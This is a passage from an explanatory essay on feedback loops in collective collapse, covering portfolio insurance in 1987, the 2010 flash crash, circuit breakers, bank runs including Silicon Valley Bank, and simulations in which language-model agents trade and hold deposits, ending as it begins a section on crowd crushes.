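of its shares when the price is S. Here σ is the yearly volatility of the shares and N is the cumulative normal distribution. With a volatility of 20 per cent and a floor of 100, the fraction is 54 per cent at a price of 100, 33 per cent at 90 and 15 per cent at 80. A fund that insures a million shares therefore sells about 205,000 of them if the price suddenly falls from 100 to 90, and another 180,000 if it falls to 80.

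The formula works for one small fund, which can sell without moving the price. The owner of a real put already has a buyer, the person who sold the option, but an insured fund has to find one while prices are falling. If many funds use the formula, they all look for buyers at once.

Funds usually sold index futures instead of shares. These contracts follow the value of a share index and are cheaper and quicker to trade than the shares themselves. When the market falls, a fund's gain on the futures it has sold offsets losses on the shares it keeps. The selling still reaches the share market through index arbitrage. For example, futures and shares might both stand at 100 before insured funds sell enough futures to push their price down to 98. Arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between two prices for the same thing, then buy futures and sell shares until both stand at 99. Because the share market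 is now 1 per cent lower, the funds' formulas require more sales.

If each fall of 1 per cent prompts enough selling to lower both markets by a further g per cent, the total fall is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) per cent.

The loop makes the total fall twice as large as the first fall when g is 0.5, and ten times as large when g is 0.9. Once g reaches 1, the fall continues until the funds have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

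### 19 October 1987

President Reagan asked a group under the banker Nicholas Brady to reconstruct the crash. The group's report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) estimated that portfolio insurance covered 60 to 90 billion dollars' worth of shares. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, the Dow Jones fell by about 10 per cent. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least 12 billion dollars' worth in response, but they had sold less than 4 billion by Friday evening. They began Monday with a backlog, and other traders who guessed this had a reason to sell first.

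On Monday morning, so many sell orders were waiting that trading in some of the largest companies started up to an hour late. The published index still used Friday's prices for these companies, so futures looked far cheaper than shares. Arbitrageurs placed orders to sell shares to profit from the gap, and the shares then opened much lower. Later in the day, the New York Stock Exchange's order system became too overloaded for arbitrageurs to rely on, and many withdrew. Futures then fell well below shares, and the gap discouraged people from buying shares.

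By the close, the Dow had lost 508 points, or 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day fall. Futures on the S&P 500, a broader index, had lost about 29 per cent. According to the task force, insurers sold futures worth about 4 billion dollars that day and shares worth about 2 billion.

### When other investors misread a sale

Six billion dollars was only about 15 per cent of that day's trading in shares and futures. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990), Gérard Gennotte and Hayne Leland proposed an explanation for how it could move prices so far. Leland had invented portfolio insurance and co-founded a firm that sold it.

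In their model, some investors know about companies' prospects, some know how much of the selling comes from insurance, and most know only the price. When the price falls, this last group can't tell whether the sellers have bad news or are following a formula. They partly assume bad news, so they buy less than they would if they knew the selling came from insurance. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which causes the insurers to sell more.

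A simplified example with invented price effects shows how strong this effect can be. The task force's figures imply that insurers would sell about 1.2 billion dollars' worth for each fall of 1 per cent. Suppose that a sale of a billion dollars lowers prices by 0.1 per cent if everyone knows that it carries no news, and by 0.6 per cent if most investors suspect that it does. Multiplying these price effects by 1.2 gives a loop factor g of 0.12 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. After the loop has run its course, the original sale has lowered prices by 0.11 per cent in the first case and by 2.1 per cent in the second. The misreading alone makes the fall six times as large, and the loop increases this to about nineteen times.

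In Gennotte and Leland's model, the price can have two stable levels, and a slight increase in selling can make it jump straight from the upper level to the lower one. They propose that portfolio insurers announce their sales in advance so that nobody mistakes the sales for a reaction to bad news.

### Other causes of the 1987 crash

Portfolio insurance can't fully explain the 1987 crash. Richard Roll compared 23 national markets in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) and found that all fell that month, 19 by more than 20 per cent. In local currencies, the American fall was the fifth smallest, although portfolio insurance was mostly an American practice. Several Asian markets had fallen sharply on Monday before New York opened.

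Share prices had risen by more than 40 per cent between January and August, and many people already considered the market a bubble. Real news also came in the week before the crash, when the government reported a large trade deficit and a committee of Congress proposed a tax that would have made takeovers less profitable. GAO's *Financial Markets* (1988), a preliminary study by the auditors of the US Congress, attributed the crash to "a confluence of macroeconomic, political, psychological, and trading factors".

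The Dow took fifteen months to regain its level of the Friday before the crash. If forced sales alone had pushed prices down, they would probably have recovered sooner once the sales stopped, although a market stuck at the lower of Gennotte and Leland's two price levels would also recover slowly. It seems most likely that investors had reasons to sell and that the feedback loop made the fall faster and deeper. How much deeper is unknown, because there is no way to observe how far prices would have fallen without portfolio insurance.

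### 6 May 2010

The second crash left a much better record because computers had logged every trade. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its executive summary, which the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces, follows the afternoon almost second by second.

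Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m., standing orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators didn't name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. Its selling program aimed for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 in an earlier sale had taken more than five hours.

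High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers and had accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of them. Their trading in those minutes came to nearly 140,000 contracts, and because the fund's program set its selling rate by trading volume, it sold faster. The E-mini fell by 3 per cent. Arbitrageurs bought it and sold shares, as in 1987, so a large fund that tracks the same index fell by 3 per cent too.

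In the 14 seconds between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, with few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Buyers' standing orders shrank to 58 million dollars, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped by another 1.7 per cent.

At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Duffy (2010), the exchange's executive chairman, told the Senate that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 three minutes later.

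The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many dealers' systems had paused automatically when prices suddenly fell, and some dealers withdrew because they feared a disaster they hadn't yet heard about. Ordinary sell orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post to satisfy a duty to quote when they don't want to trade. Some shares sold for a penny and others for 100,000 dollars. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

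The fund's rule also contained a loop. Suppose that each contract it sells changes hands n times before reaching a buyer who keeps it. Each sale then adds n contracts to the volume, and the program sells 9 per cent of that in the next minute, so the loop factor is 0.09n. The effect dies away if contracts change hands five times (a factor of 0.45) but grows if they change hands twelve times (1.08). High trading volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, and whoever chose the rule presumably relied on this, but in those 14 seconds the volume came mostly from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

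### The dispute over the flash crash

The fund's order was small compared with the day's trading of about 5.1 million contracts, and researchers disagree about how much it explains. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts. It found that the 16 most active high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days studied, and smaller dealers held at most 1,500. In the minutes before the low point, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy, several times what these middlemen would hold.

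On 6 May, the relationship between prices and the high-frequency traders' holdings was the same as on the three days before. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues stated that such traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it by taking the last orders at a given price just before it moved. This hardly matters on ordinary days, because prices soon move back, but during the crash it accelerated the fall. The finding matters for any safety test that observes how programs behave on normal days, because these programs became harmful without changing their behaviour. But the data are confidential, and the researchers doubted that anyone else would ever be able to check their results.

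Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen offer a different explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets*. They studied the fund's own trades and found that half of its sell orders waited for a buyer at a stated price, which is less reckless than the official account suggests. They argue that the link between the E-mini and the shares it represents broke down when arbitrageurs stopped connecting buyers in one market with sellers in another. On this view, a seller of moderate size overwhelmed one market because its orders could not reach buyers in the others, even though there may have been enough buyers across all the markets together.

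When Duffy testified two weeks after the crash, the exchange's own review had found no evidence of improper activity. Five years later, in 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with "spoofing", which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply and demand. On the day of the crash, his program had held sell orders worth up to $200 million just above the market price for over two hours. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

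Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may have reduced the number of buyers beforehand, but Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) that they were very unlikely to have caused the crash. Even if they contributed, there is no sign that Sarao foresaw a crash and tried to cause it. He planned to deceive other traders for a modest profit. The explanations are also compatible, since a nervous market, a careless selling rule, traders with small holdings, a broken link and some fraud could each have pushed the loop factor closer to 1.

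### Circuit breakers

The Brady report recommended circuit breakers, rules that stop trading after a large fall, and US exchanges adopted them in 1988. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The 7 per cent limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. After the flash crash, regulators added pauses for individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the first version, a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 share that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

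A trading halt breaks the feedback loop because programs that react to prices and volume receive no new data. During the halt, people can check for news and buyers can place orders. The Chicago exchange uses a five-second halt, which starts when a chain of automatic sell orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points and ends with an auction that matches waiting orders at a single price. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting buyers return.

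The company has an interest in saying so, and the price might have turned at that moment anyway. But the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. Its selling had seemed to drive the market down six minutes earlier, but could no longer do so once buyers had come back. This supports the idea that the fall depended more on a lack of buyers than on the amount for sale.

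Circuit breakers can also speed up selling. If investors expect trading to stop at a certain price, those who need cash have a reason to sell before the price gets there. Economists call this the magnet effect. Gould (1988) told Congress eight months after the 1987 crash that narrow price limits with frequent shutdowns were "self-defeating".

China's experience fits his warning. On 4 January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5 per cent and a closure for the rest of the day at 7 per cent. The market reached both limits that day, falling from the first to the second within a few minutes after trading resumed. Three days later, it reached both within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. In New York, on 27 October 1997, the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a half-hour halt. After the halt, it fell another 200 points in less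 than half an hour, and the exchange closed early.

These cases don't prove that the limits caused the selling, because a market that has just fallen by 5 per cent often has reasons to fall further. But China's second limit was only two percentage points below its first, so anyone who still wanted to sell had very little time. The wider American limits give sellers more room, and a pause of a few seconds gives holders little reason to fear that they won't be able to sell.

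### Simulated markets with language-model traders

Programs built on large language models (LLMs) now trade with real money. By September 2026, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade. Several research groups have built simulated markets to study how such agents behave together. One group found that LLM traders that read the same misleading commentary misprice shares together, and that the effect is stronger with more capable models.

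Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested whether such agents could cause or worsen a crash. They began with single decisions, giving GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a holding of 300 shares, the recent prices and sometimes an unconfirmed headline about a fraud investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without a headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if it had already lost money on the shares.

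The researchers then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a simulated market for a single stock worth 100 dollars a share. Price changes depend on how many more shares traders are selling than buying, and on random noise. "Value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below 100. Each agent decides once every four minutes, which is about how long one popular trading system takes to decide.

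The 9.2 per cent fall in Wang and Saxena's best-known result comes almost directly from these settings. An outside trader sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The value traders buy shares that fast only when the price is 733/80, or about 9.2 dollars, too low. Wang and Saxena chose the order to make the fall about as large as that of 2010. They did not reproduce how the 2010 crash happened, since their market has no high-frequency traders or separate futures market.

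With 400 DeepSeek agents, the same order makes the price fall by 17.3 per cent. As the price drops, the agents' holdings show a loss, they sell everything, and the price drops further. Gemini agents deepen the fall only to 10.8 per cent, and Luna agents don't deepen it at all. The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up:

| Setting | Fall without agents (%) | Fall with 400 agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
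| Standard, DeepSeek | 9.2 | 17.3 |
| Decisions every minute instead of every four | 9.2 | 35.9 |
| Each agent has its own cycle, from 1 to 10 minutes | 9.2 | 13.3 |
| The three models mixed | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Twice as many value traders | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| With the US exchanges' pause for single shares | 9.2 | 12.9 |

The false headline was more dangerous than falling prices. On its own it lowered the price by 0.1 per cent, but with 300 or more agents of any one model, it caused a fall of at least 5 per cent in every run. The exchanges' pause never started in the headline runs, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the rule's reference price, an average, fell during that time. Staggering the agents by giving them cycles of different lengths helped here too. With staggering, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs, though 600 still did so in 97 per cent.

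Some features of the simulation exaggerate the danger. All the agents hold the same share, and the market is so thin that selling 12 million dollars' worth over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 per cent. This is similar to the market for a small company's shares, and far thinner than the E-mini market. In a market five times as deep, it takes about 1,500 agents to cause a crash reliably. That is only 1 per cent of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to own the same share and run on the same model. The simulation's estimates of how DeepSeek responds in each situation are uncertain because they are based on only nine answers, though resampling those answers still gave falls of 15.8 to 18.1 per cent.

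In another respect, the simulation makes crashes too mild. Its value traders know the true price, never run out of money and never panic, whereas on 6 May 2010 nearly all the buyers withdrew. The result therefore shows only that the mechanism is possible in a small simulated market where prices recover within minutes.

The simulation is also relevant to incoherent AI, because its agents are not very coherent. Gemini often buys after a fall if it has just acquired its shares, but sometimes sells after the same fall if it has lost 3 per cent on them. The purchase price doesn't affect what a share will do next, so an investor who only wanted to be richer would ignore it, except for tax reasons. The models are also sensitive to details of wording. When Gemini read a famous 2013 hoax claiming that an explosion had injured Barack Obama, it sold in 28 per cent of cases. When the researchers replaced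 his name with "the President", it no longer recognised the hoax and sold in 96 per cent.

The agents' errors don't cancel out despite this inconsistency, because all the agents see the same price and headline at any given moment. Wang and Saxena mention another study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, based on the formula for averaging correlated errors.

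Two simple rules outside the model removed most of the harm. One freezes an agent's orders after a sudden fall, without waiting for the model to respond. The other stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent. With either rule, the outside order again lowered the price by only 9.2 per cent. But when the researchers changed the second rule to sell the agent's shares at the same limit, as many investors' stop-loss orders do, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits, just as portfolio insurers' sales triggered further sales in 1987.

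## Bank runs: collapse from individually reasonable withdrawals

A bank run can begin before the bank has lost anything, because depositors react to what they expect other depositors to do, whereas traders in a market crash react to prices that have already fallen. Runs are possible because a bank lends depositors' money for years, as mortgages and business loans, while promising that they can have it back at any time. On most days few people want their money, and the bank pays them from its cash. If many want it at once, the bank has to sell long-term assets quickly, usually at a loss.

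### Why banks take the risk

The standard explanation of bank runs is the model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983; reprinted 2000). *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates it with 100 people who each have one unit of money. Each can invest it in a project that pays 2 after two years, or 1 if ended after the first year. Twenty-five of them will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

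People who invest alone get 1 if they are unlucky and 2 if they are lucky. A bank can reduce this gap by pooling their money and offering 1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and 1.813 to anyone who waits for two. If only the 25 unlucky depositors withdraw early, the bank pays them 32 units by ending 32 of its 100 projects. The other 68 projects double in value and pay 136 units, which gives each of the remaining 75 depositors 1.813.

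The bank's average payment is 1.68, compared with 1.75 for investing alone, but most people will give up a little money to avoid a bad outcome. Diamond represents this preference by scoring a payment c as 1 − 1/c. The bank's offer has an average score of 0.391, compared with 0.375 for investing alone.

The bank in effect sells insurance against a sudden need for cash. An ordinary insurer couldn't sell this insurance, because it can't check who really needs the money. The bank can't check either, so it must also pay people who withdraw out of fear.

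### Two possible outcomes

If a fraction f of the depositors withdraw after one year, each of those who wait receives

2(1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f).

The payment for waiting is 1.81 if 25 people withdraw early and 1.63 if 40 do. It equals the early payment of 1.28 when f is 0.5625. Waiting pays slightly more than leaving with 56 early withdrawals (1.29) and slightly less with 57 (1.26). If 79 people withdraw early, the bank runs out of money in the first year, since 79 × 1.28 is more than 100, and those who wait get nothing.

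This is strategic complementarity, meaning that a person gains more from an act when more people do it. It gives the model two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In one, the 25 who need cash withdraw and everyone else waits. In the other, all 100 try to withdraw, 78 of them get 1.28 and the rest get almost nothing. The bank then pays out 100 units in total instead of 168, but no depositor would gain by being the only one to wait.

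A small change in expectations won't move depositors from one outcome to the other. A depositor who expects 27 withdrawals will stay, and one who expects 97 will leave. Diamond concludes that a run on a calm bank requires something that nearly everyone sees and believes that others see. A newspaper report that the bank is in trouble could be enough, even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect others to act on it. For the same reason, he notes, it made sense for a bank to have a large lobby, so that queues did not extend into the street.

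Every depositor in this model is coherent. Each wants as much money as possible by the time they need it and correctly works out how to get it. But the group has no aim, and it can lose 68 units that every member would have liked to share.

Inconsistent depositors might be safer for the bank if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each of the 75 people who don't need cash has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing by mistake. About seven or eight will, and those who wait will still get about 1.73. It would take 32 mistakes to make waiting the worse choice, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. But if all 75 believe the same false report, they all withdraw and the bank fails.

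### What starts a run

A model with two equilibria doesn't predict which of them will occur. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games, a way around this problem. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used the method in 1998 to study currency crises, and Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied it to the Diamond–Dybvig bank in 2005. Goldstein and Pauzner assume that each depositor has slightly different information about the bank's health.

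A depositor with terrible news about the bank will withdraw whatever the others do. Someone whose news is a little better knows that some others probably have terrible news and will withdraw, so she has a reason to withdraw too. The same reasoning then applies to depositors with slightly better news than hers, and so on. Similar reasoning works in the other direction, starting from depositors whose news is so good that they would stay whatever the others did. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and everyone with worse news than that withdraws.

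A simplified version shows where the cutoff lies. Let s be the largest share of its deposits that a bank can lose and still survive. A depositor who stays gains g if the bank survives and loses L if it fails. Someone whose news is exactly at the cutoff has no idea whether most people's news is better or worse than hers, so she considers every share of withdrawals from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. For her, the bank's chance of survival is therefore s. She is indifferent between staying and leaving when sg = (1 − s)L, so the cutoff is

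s* = L / (g + L).

If depositors earn 2 per cent interest by staying but would lose 10 per cent if the bank failed, the cutoff is 10/12, or about 0.83. A bank that could survive losing 80 per cent of its deposits would still suffer a run, because its depositors could lose five times as much by staying as they could gain.

On this account, bad news about the bank determines whether a run happens, but the bank might still have survived if everyone had left their money in. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that such predictions are only as reliable as their assumptions about what each depositor knows. Those assumptions are hard to check when depositors get much of their news from each other during the run.

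### Whether runs only hit weak banks

Some economists think that self-fulfilling panics are rare and that depositors mostly run from banks that are already failing. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason studied the Chicago panic of June 1932 and found that the banks that failed had already been weaker than those that survived. In *Failing Banks*, Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner examined about 160 years of American bank records. They found that losses had usually been building before a bank failed, and that its published accounts would have helped predict the failure, even when there was a run.

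This is strong evidence against the idea that runs happen at random, but weaker evidence against global games, which also predict that runs hit weak banks. The remaining disagreement is over whether those banks could have survived if their depositors had stayed. Correia and colleagues think most could not have, partly because the assets of failed banks fetched so little afterwards. But the failure itself may have caused some of that loss, since a bank's loans are worth less once the people who know the borrowers have gone.

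Depositors may also withdraw for reasons that have nothing to do with their bank. A critique of Diamond and Dybvig published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites Barrie Wigmore's argument that the American run of 1933 was a run on the dollar. People expected President Roosevelt to devalue the currency, so they withdrew their money from banks they considered sound in order to exchange it for gold.

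### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew quickly during the technology boom and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and by the end of the year the bank had unrecorded losses of about 15 billion dollars, nearly as much as its shareholders' capital. According to Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, economists at the Federal Reserve, such losses need not make a bank insolvent if it holds the bonds until they are repaid. SVB could hold them that long only if its depositors kept their money in the bank, but about 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured.

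On the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of 1.8 billion dollars and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew 42 billion dollars the next day. CNN's *SVB collapse was driven by ‘the first Twitter fueled bank run’* (2023) reported that this left the bank with a negative cash balance of about 1 billion dollars. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, later told Congress that customers had queued withdrawals of about 100 billion more for Friday. Together, the two days' withdrawals would have been over 80 per cent of the bank's 173 billion dollars in deposits at the end of 2022.

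Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank in the middle of the day on a Friday. Metrick (2024) writes in *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the Panic of 2023* that they had waited for the weekend in every other bank failure since the Great Depression. The collapse was then the second-largest bank failure in American history.

The Federal Reserve (2023) review, which Barr led, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and blamed the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. SVB therefore fits the view that runs hit weak banks, but weakness doesn't explain the timing, since the losses on its bonds had existed for months. Rajan and Ruaño estimate that if SVB had been forced to sell its long-term assets at 15 per cent below their book value, it could have paid depositors 93 cents per dollar. That discount is their assumption, but it shows why a large customer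 might hurry, since the first to leave got everything back and the rest risked losing 7 per cent or having their money frozen.

The run was exceptionally fast, as these figures from the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) show:

| Bank | Start of run | Deposits insured (%) | Deposits withdrawn (%) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15 | 30 | 10 days |
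| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74 | 10.1 | 16 days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61 | 4.4 | 19 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6 | 25 | 1 day |

Many people blamed smartphones and social media for the run. J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues found that banks discussed more on Twitter before the run lost more of their share value during it, even after allowing for bond losses and uninsured deposits. The effect was stronger for banks already at risk. Share prices are only an indirect measure of what depositors did.

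The St. Louis Fed doubts that technology was the main cause, because there is little sign that depositors in 1984 or 2008 waited several days for technical reasons. It gives more weight to how closely connected or similar SVB's depositors were. Many were start-ups backed by the same venture-capital investors, so a few warnings could reach the holders of a large share of the deposits. *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, the blogger veridelisi's summary of a study by the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reports that SVB's largest depositors held 39 per cent of its deposits. The two explanations are compatible, since these customers may have warned each other partly on Twitter.

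The run spread to other banks. Marco Cipriani and colleagues, in a study cited by Rajan and Ruaño, used payments data to identify 22 banks with run-like withdrawals. A few large depositors accounted for most of the outflow, and the banks tended to have weak balance sheets. Signature Bank failed that weekend, and First Republic failed on 1 May, even though other banks had deposited 30 billion dollars with it to restore confidence. But most banks lost little. Deposits outside the 25 largest fell by 108 billion dollars, or 1.9 per cent, in the week to 15 March, according to Axios' *Small bank deposits fall, but not by much* (2023).

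### Ways to stop a run

The oldest remedy is for the bank to suspend payments. In Diamond's example, the bank could announce that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask. The other 75 would then be sure of getting 1.813 by waiting, so they would have no reason to hurry and the bank would never have to turn them away. This works only if depositors believe the announcement and the bank knows how many people need cash. If 35 people need it one year, ten of them can't get it. American banks often suspended payments before the country had deposit insurance, and Diamond notes that depositors disliked it.

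Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because a depositor gets the promised money even if the bank fails. In the cutoff formula, it reduces both L and s* to zero. A private insurer could run out of money in a general panic, but a government can raise taxes. If depositors believe the government's promise, it may rarely have to pay. The drawback is that insured depositors stop caring what the bank does with their money. As Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren’t Madness* explains, this can lead a bank to take excessive risks, since it knows a risky investment won't start a run. Governments therefore need to supervise the banks they insure, and that supervision failed at SVB.

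Deposit insurance in the United States covers up to 250,000 dollars per depositor at each bank, far less than many companies need to pay their staff. On the Sunday after SVB closed, the government promised to protect all deposits there and at Signature. The FDIC put the cost of covering the uninsured depositors at about 16 billion dollars and charged it to other banks, mainly large ones. The promise probably helped prevent further runs, but large depositors at other banks may now expect the same treatment and be less careful about risk.

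A central bank can also act as lender of last resort, lending to a bank in trouble so that it doesn't have to sell its assets cheaply. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that the Great Depression was so severe partly because the Federal Reserve lent too little. But depositors can't be sure in advance that the central bank will lend, so the prospect of a loan may not calm them. A loan can also keep a hopeless bank open while informed depositors leave, leaving others to bear the losses. The bank must also be ready to borrow. SVB had not prepared its bonds for use as collateral and couldn't raise cash quickly enough. After it failed, the Federal Reserve offered banks loans for the full face value of their bonds. These loans spared banks from forced sales but most helped those that had taken the same risk as SVB.

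### AI systems as depositors

Companies may soon let AI agents move their cash between banks. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that this could make financial crises faster and more severe. They say an institution facing a shock must choose between running and staying, and the wrong choice can bankrupt it. AI can assess the shock and act so quickly that a crisis that used to take days or weeks might take minutes or hours, leaving the authorities little time to respond. They have not measured this effect, and SVB's customers withdrew a quarter of its deposits in a day without such agents. AI would make a larger difference at banks whose customers are slow to notice trouble or don't know each other.

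Rajan and Ruaño simulated depositors with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini. They first gave it the choices from a laboratory experiment on bank runs. Like the human participants, it moved towards the safer bank as the other became more fragile, but its choices varied less than theirs. If other models' choices also vary less, AI depositors would be more likely than people to withdraw at the same time.

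They then simulated three banks resembling SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors who could read their neighbours' posts. The first two failed and the third survived, as in 2023. But the researchers had scripted part of SVB's decline and based the settings on the real events, so this is weak confirmation. Their separate tests of how a run spreads are more informative. First Republic failed in 4 of 20 simulations when the banks shared some customers but its depositors could not read each other's posts, and in 1 of 20 when its depositors could read each other's posts but the banks shared no customers. With both conditions, it failed in 13 of 20.

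*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) reports a newer experiment with more recent models. Fifteen copies of the same model each held a deposit at one bank for up to 12 rounds. A depositor could withdraw 1.00 per unit at any time, or receive 1.114 at the end if the bank survived. The bank's long-term assets would pay 1.131 at the end but only 0.85 if sold early. The depositors could see the bank's reserves and the previous round's withdrawals, but they could not communicate. In each round, each depositor stated its probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether it withdrew.

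The bank would have survived if everyone had left their money in, but it failed in 27 of 35 runs, or 77 per cent. It failed every time with four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. It never failed with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but this was the only model the researchers set to low reasoning effort, which may account for some of the difference.

Withdrawing seems to have been a reasonable choice, so these failures don't show that the models reasoned badly. By the bank's figures, it becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn about 57 per cent of their money. Those who remain then get about 0.84 per unit, a loss of 0.16, against the 0.114 they hoped to gain. Putting these numbers into the cutoff formula gives s* = 0.59, slightly more than the 0.57 that the bank can survive, though the formula is only a rough guide to a game with many rounds.

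Fu and colleagues chose settings close to such a tipping point, gave the depositors no insurance, and told them that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". The 77 per cent therefore does not estimate how often real banks would fail. But the bank runs did not depend entirely on the exact settings. When the researchers gave the bank more cash and better returns and retested four of the models, the bank still failed in 17 of 20 trials.

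The researchers also tried three ways of letting depositors commit to staying. The most successful was a coalition that depositors could form among themselves, which reduced failures from 77 to 26 per cent. Members had to give notice before withdrawing, so joining was like agreeing in advance to a suspension of payments. Paying depositors to commit worked less well, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Early commitment mattered in all three environments they studied, two of which were not banks. When depositors or other funders had committed more than 45 per cent of the money within three rounds, 82 per cent of trials succeeded, compared with 37 per cent when they had committed at most a tenth. But the depositors who refused to commit may also have been the more cautious ones, so commitment may not have caused all of the difference.

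The coalition did not help every model. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the depositors, the bank failed in all five runs without a coalition and survived in all five with one. With the two GPT models, the bank still failed in nine out of ten runs that had a coalition.

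## Crowd crushes: deaths that nobody in the crowd chose

In a crowd crush, people keep moving forward because they don't know what is happening a few metres ahead. When the crowd is dense enough, they pass on the pushes they receive, whatever they want or believe. A crush doesn't require people to learn or guess what others are doing, as a bank run does, or to join in because others do, as a riot does.

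### How a crowd kills

At two people per square metre, walkers can still choose their own path. Above about five or six, they can't avoid touching, and a push travels from body to body as a wave. The engineer John Fruin, quoted in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012), wrote that at about seven a crowd becomes "almost a fluid mass". Shock waves can then carry people three metres or more and lift them out of their shoes.

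Most victims die of compressive asphyxia. Pressure from in front and behind can leave people no room to expand their chests and breathe in, even while they are standing. Others suffocate after a fall. When one person goes down, those behind lose their support and can't control their steps, so they fall on top, and their weight stops the people at the bottom from breathing.

A crush in an alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, killed 159 people on 29 October 2022. The Korea Times' *About 10% of 2022 crowd crush deaths possibly caused by reasons besides* (2026) reports on a medical review that found 15 of the victims may have died of other injuries, such as internal bleeding. With quicker rescue, they might have lived for hours or days. The number is uncertain because the reviewers had no autopsies.

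In 2010 a crush killed 21 people at the Love Parade, a music festival in the German city of Duisburg. Helbing and Mukerji searched videos of it for signs of the stampede or mass panic that news reports often blame for such deaths. They found no sudden rush in any direction. When people screamed, those nearby tried to calm them and offered them water. A few people did try to crawl over others, but only about 20 minutes after dangerous waves had begun to pass through the crowd.

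### The social force model

The best-known model of such crowds dates from 2000. Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, treated each person as a disc that accelerates according to

m dv/dt = m(v⁰e − v)/τ + forces from other people + forces from walls.

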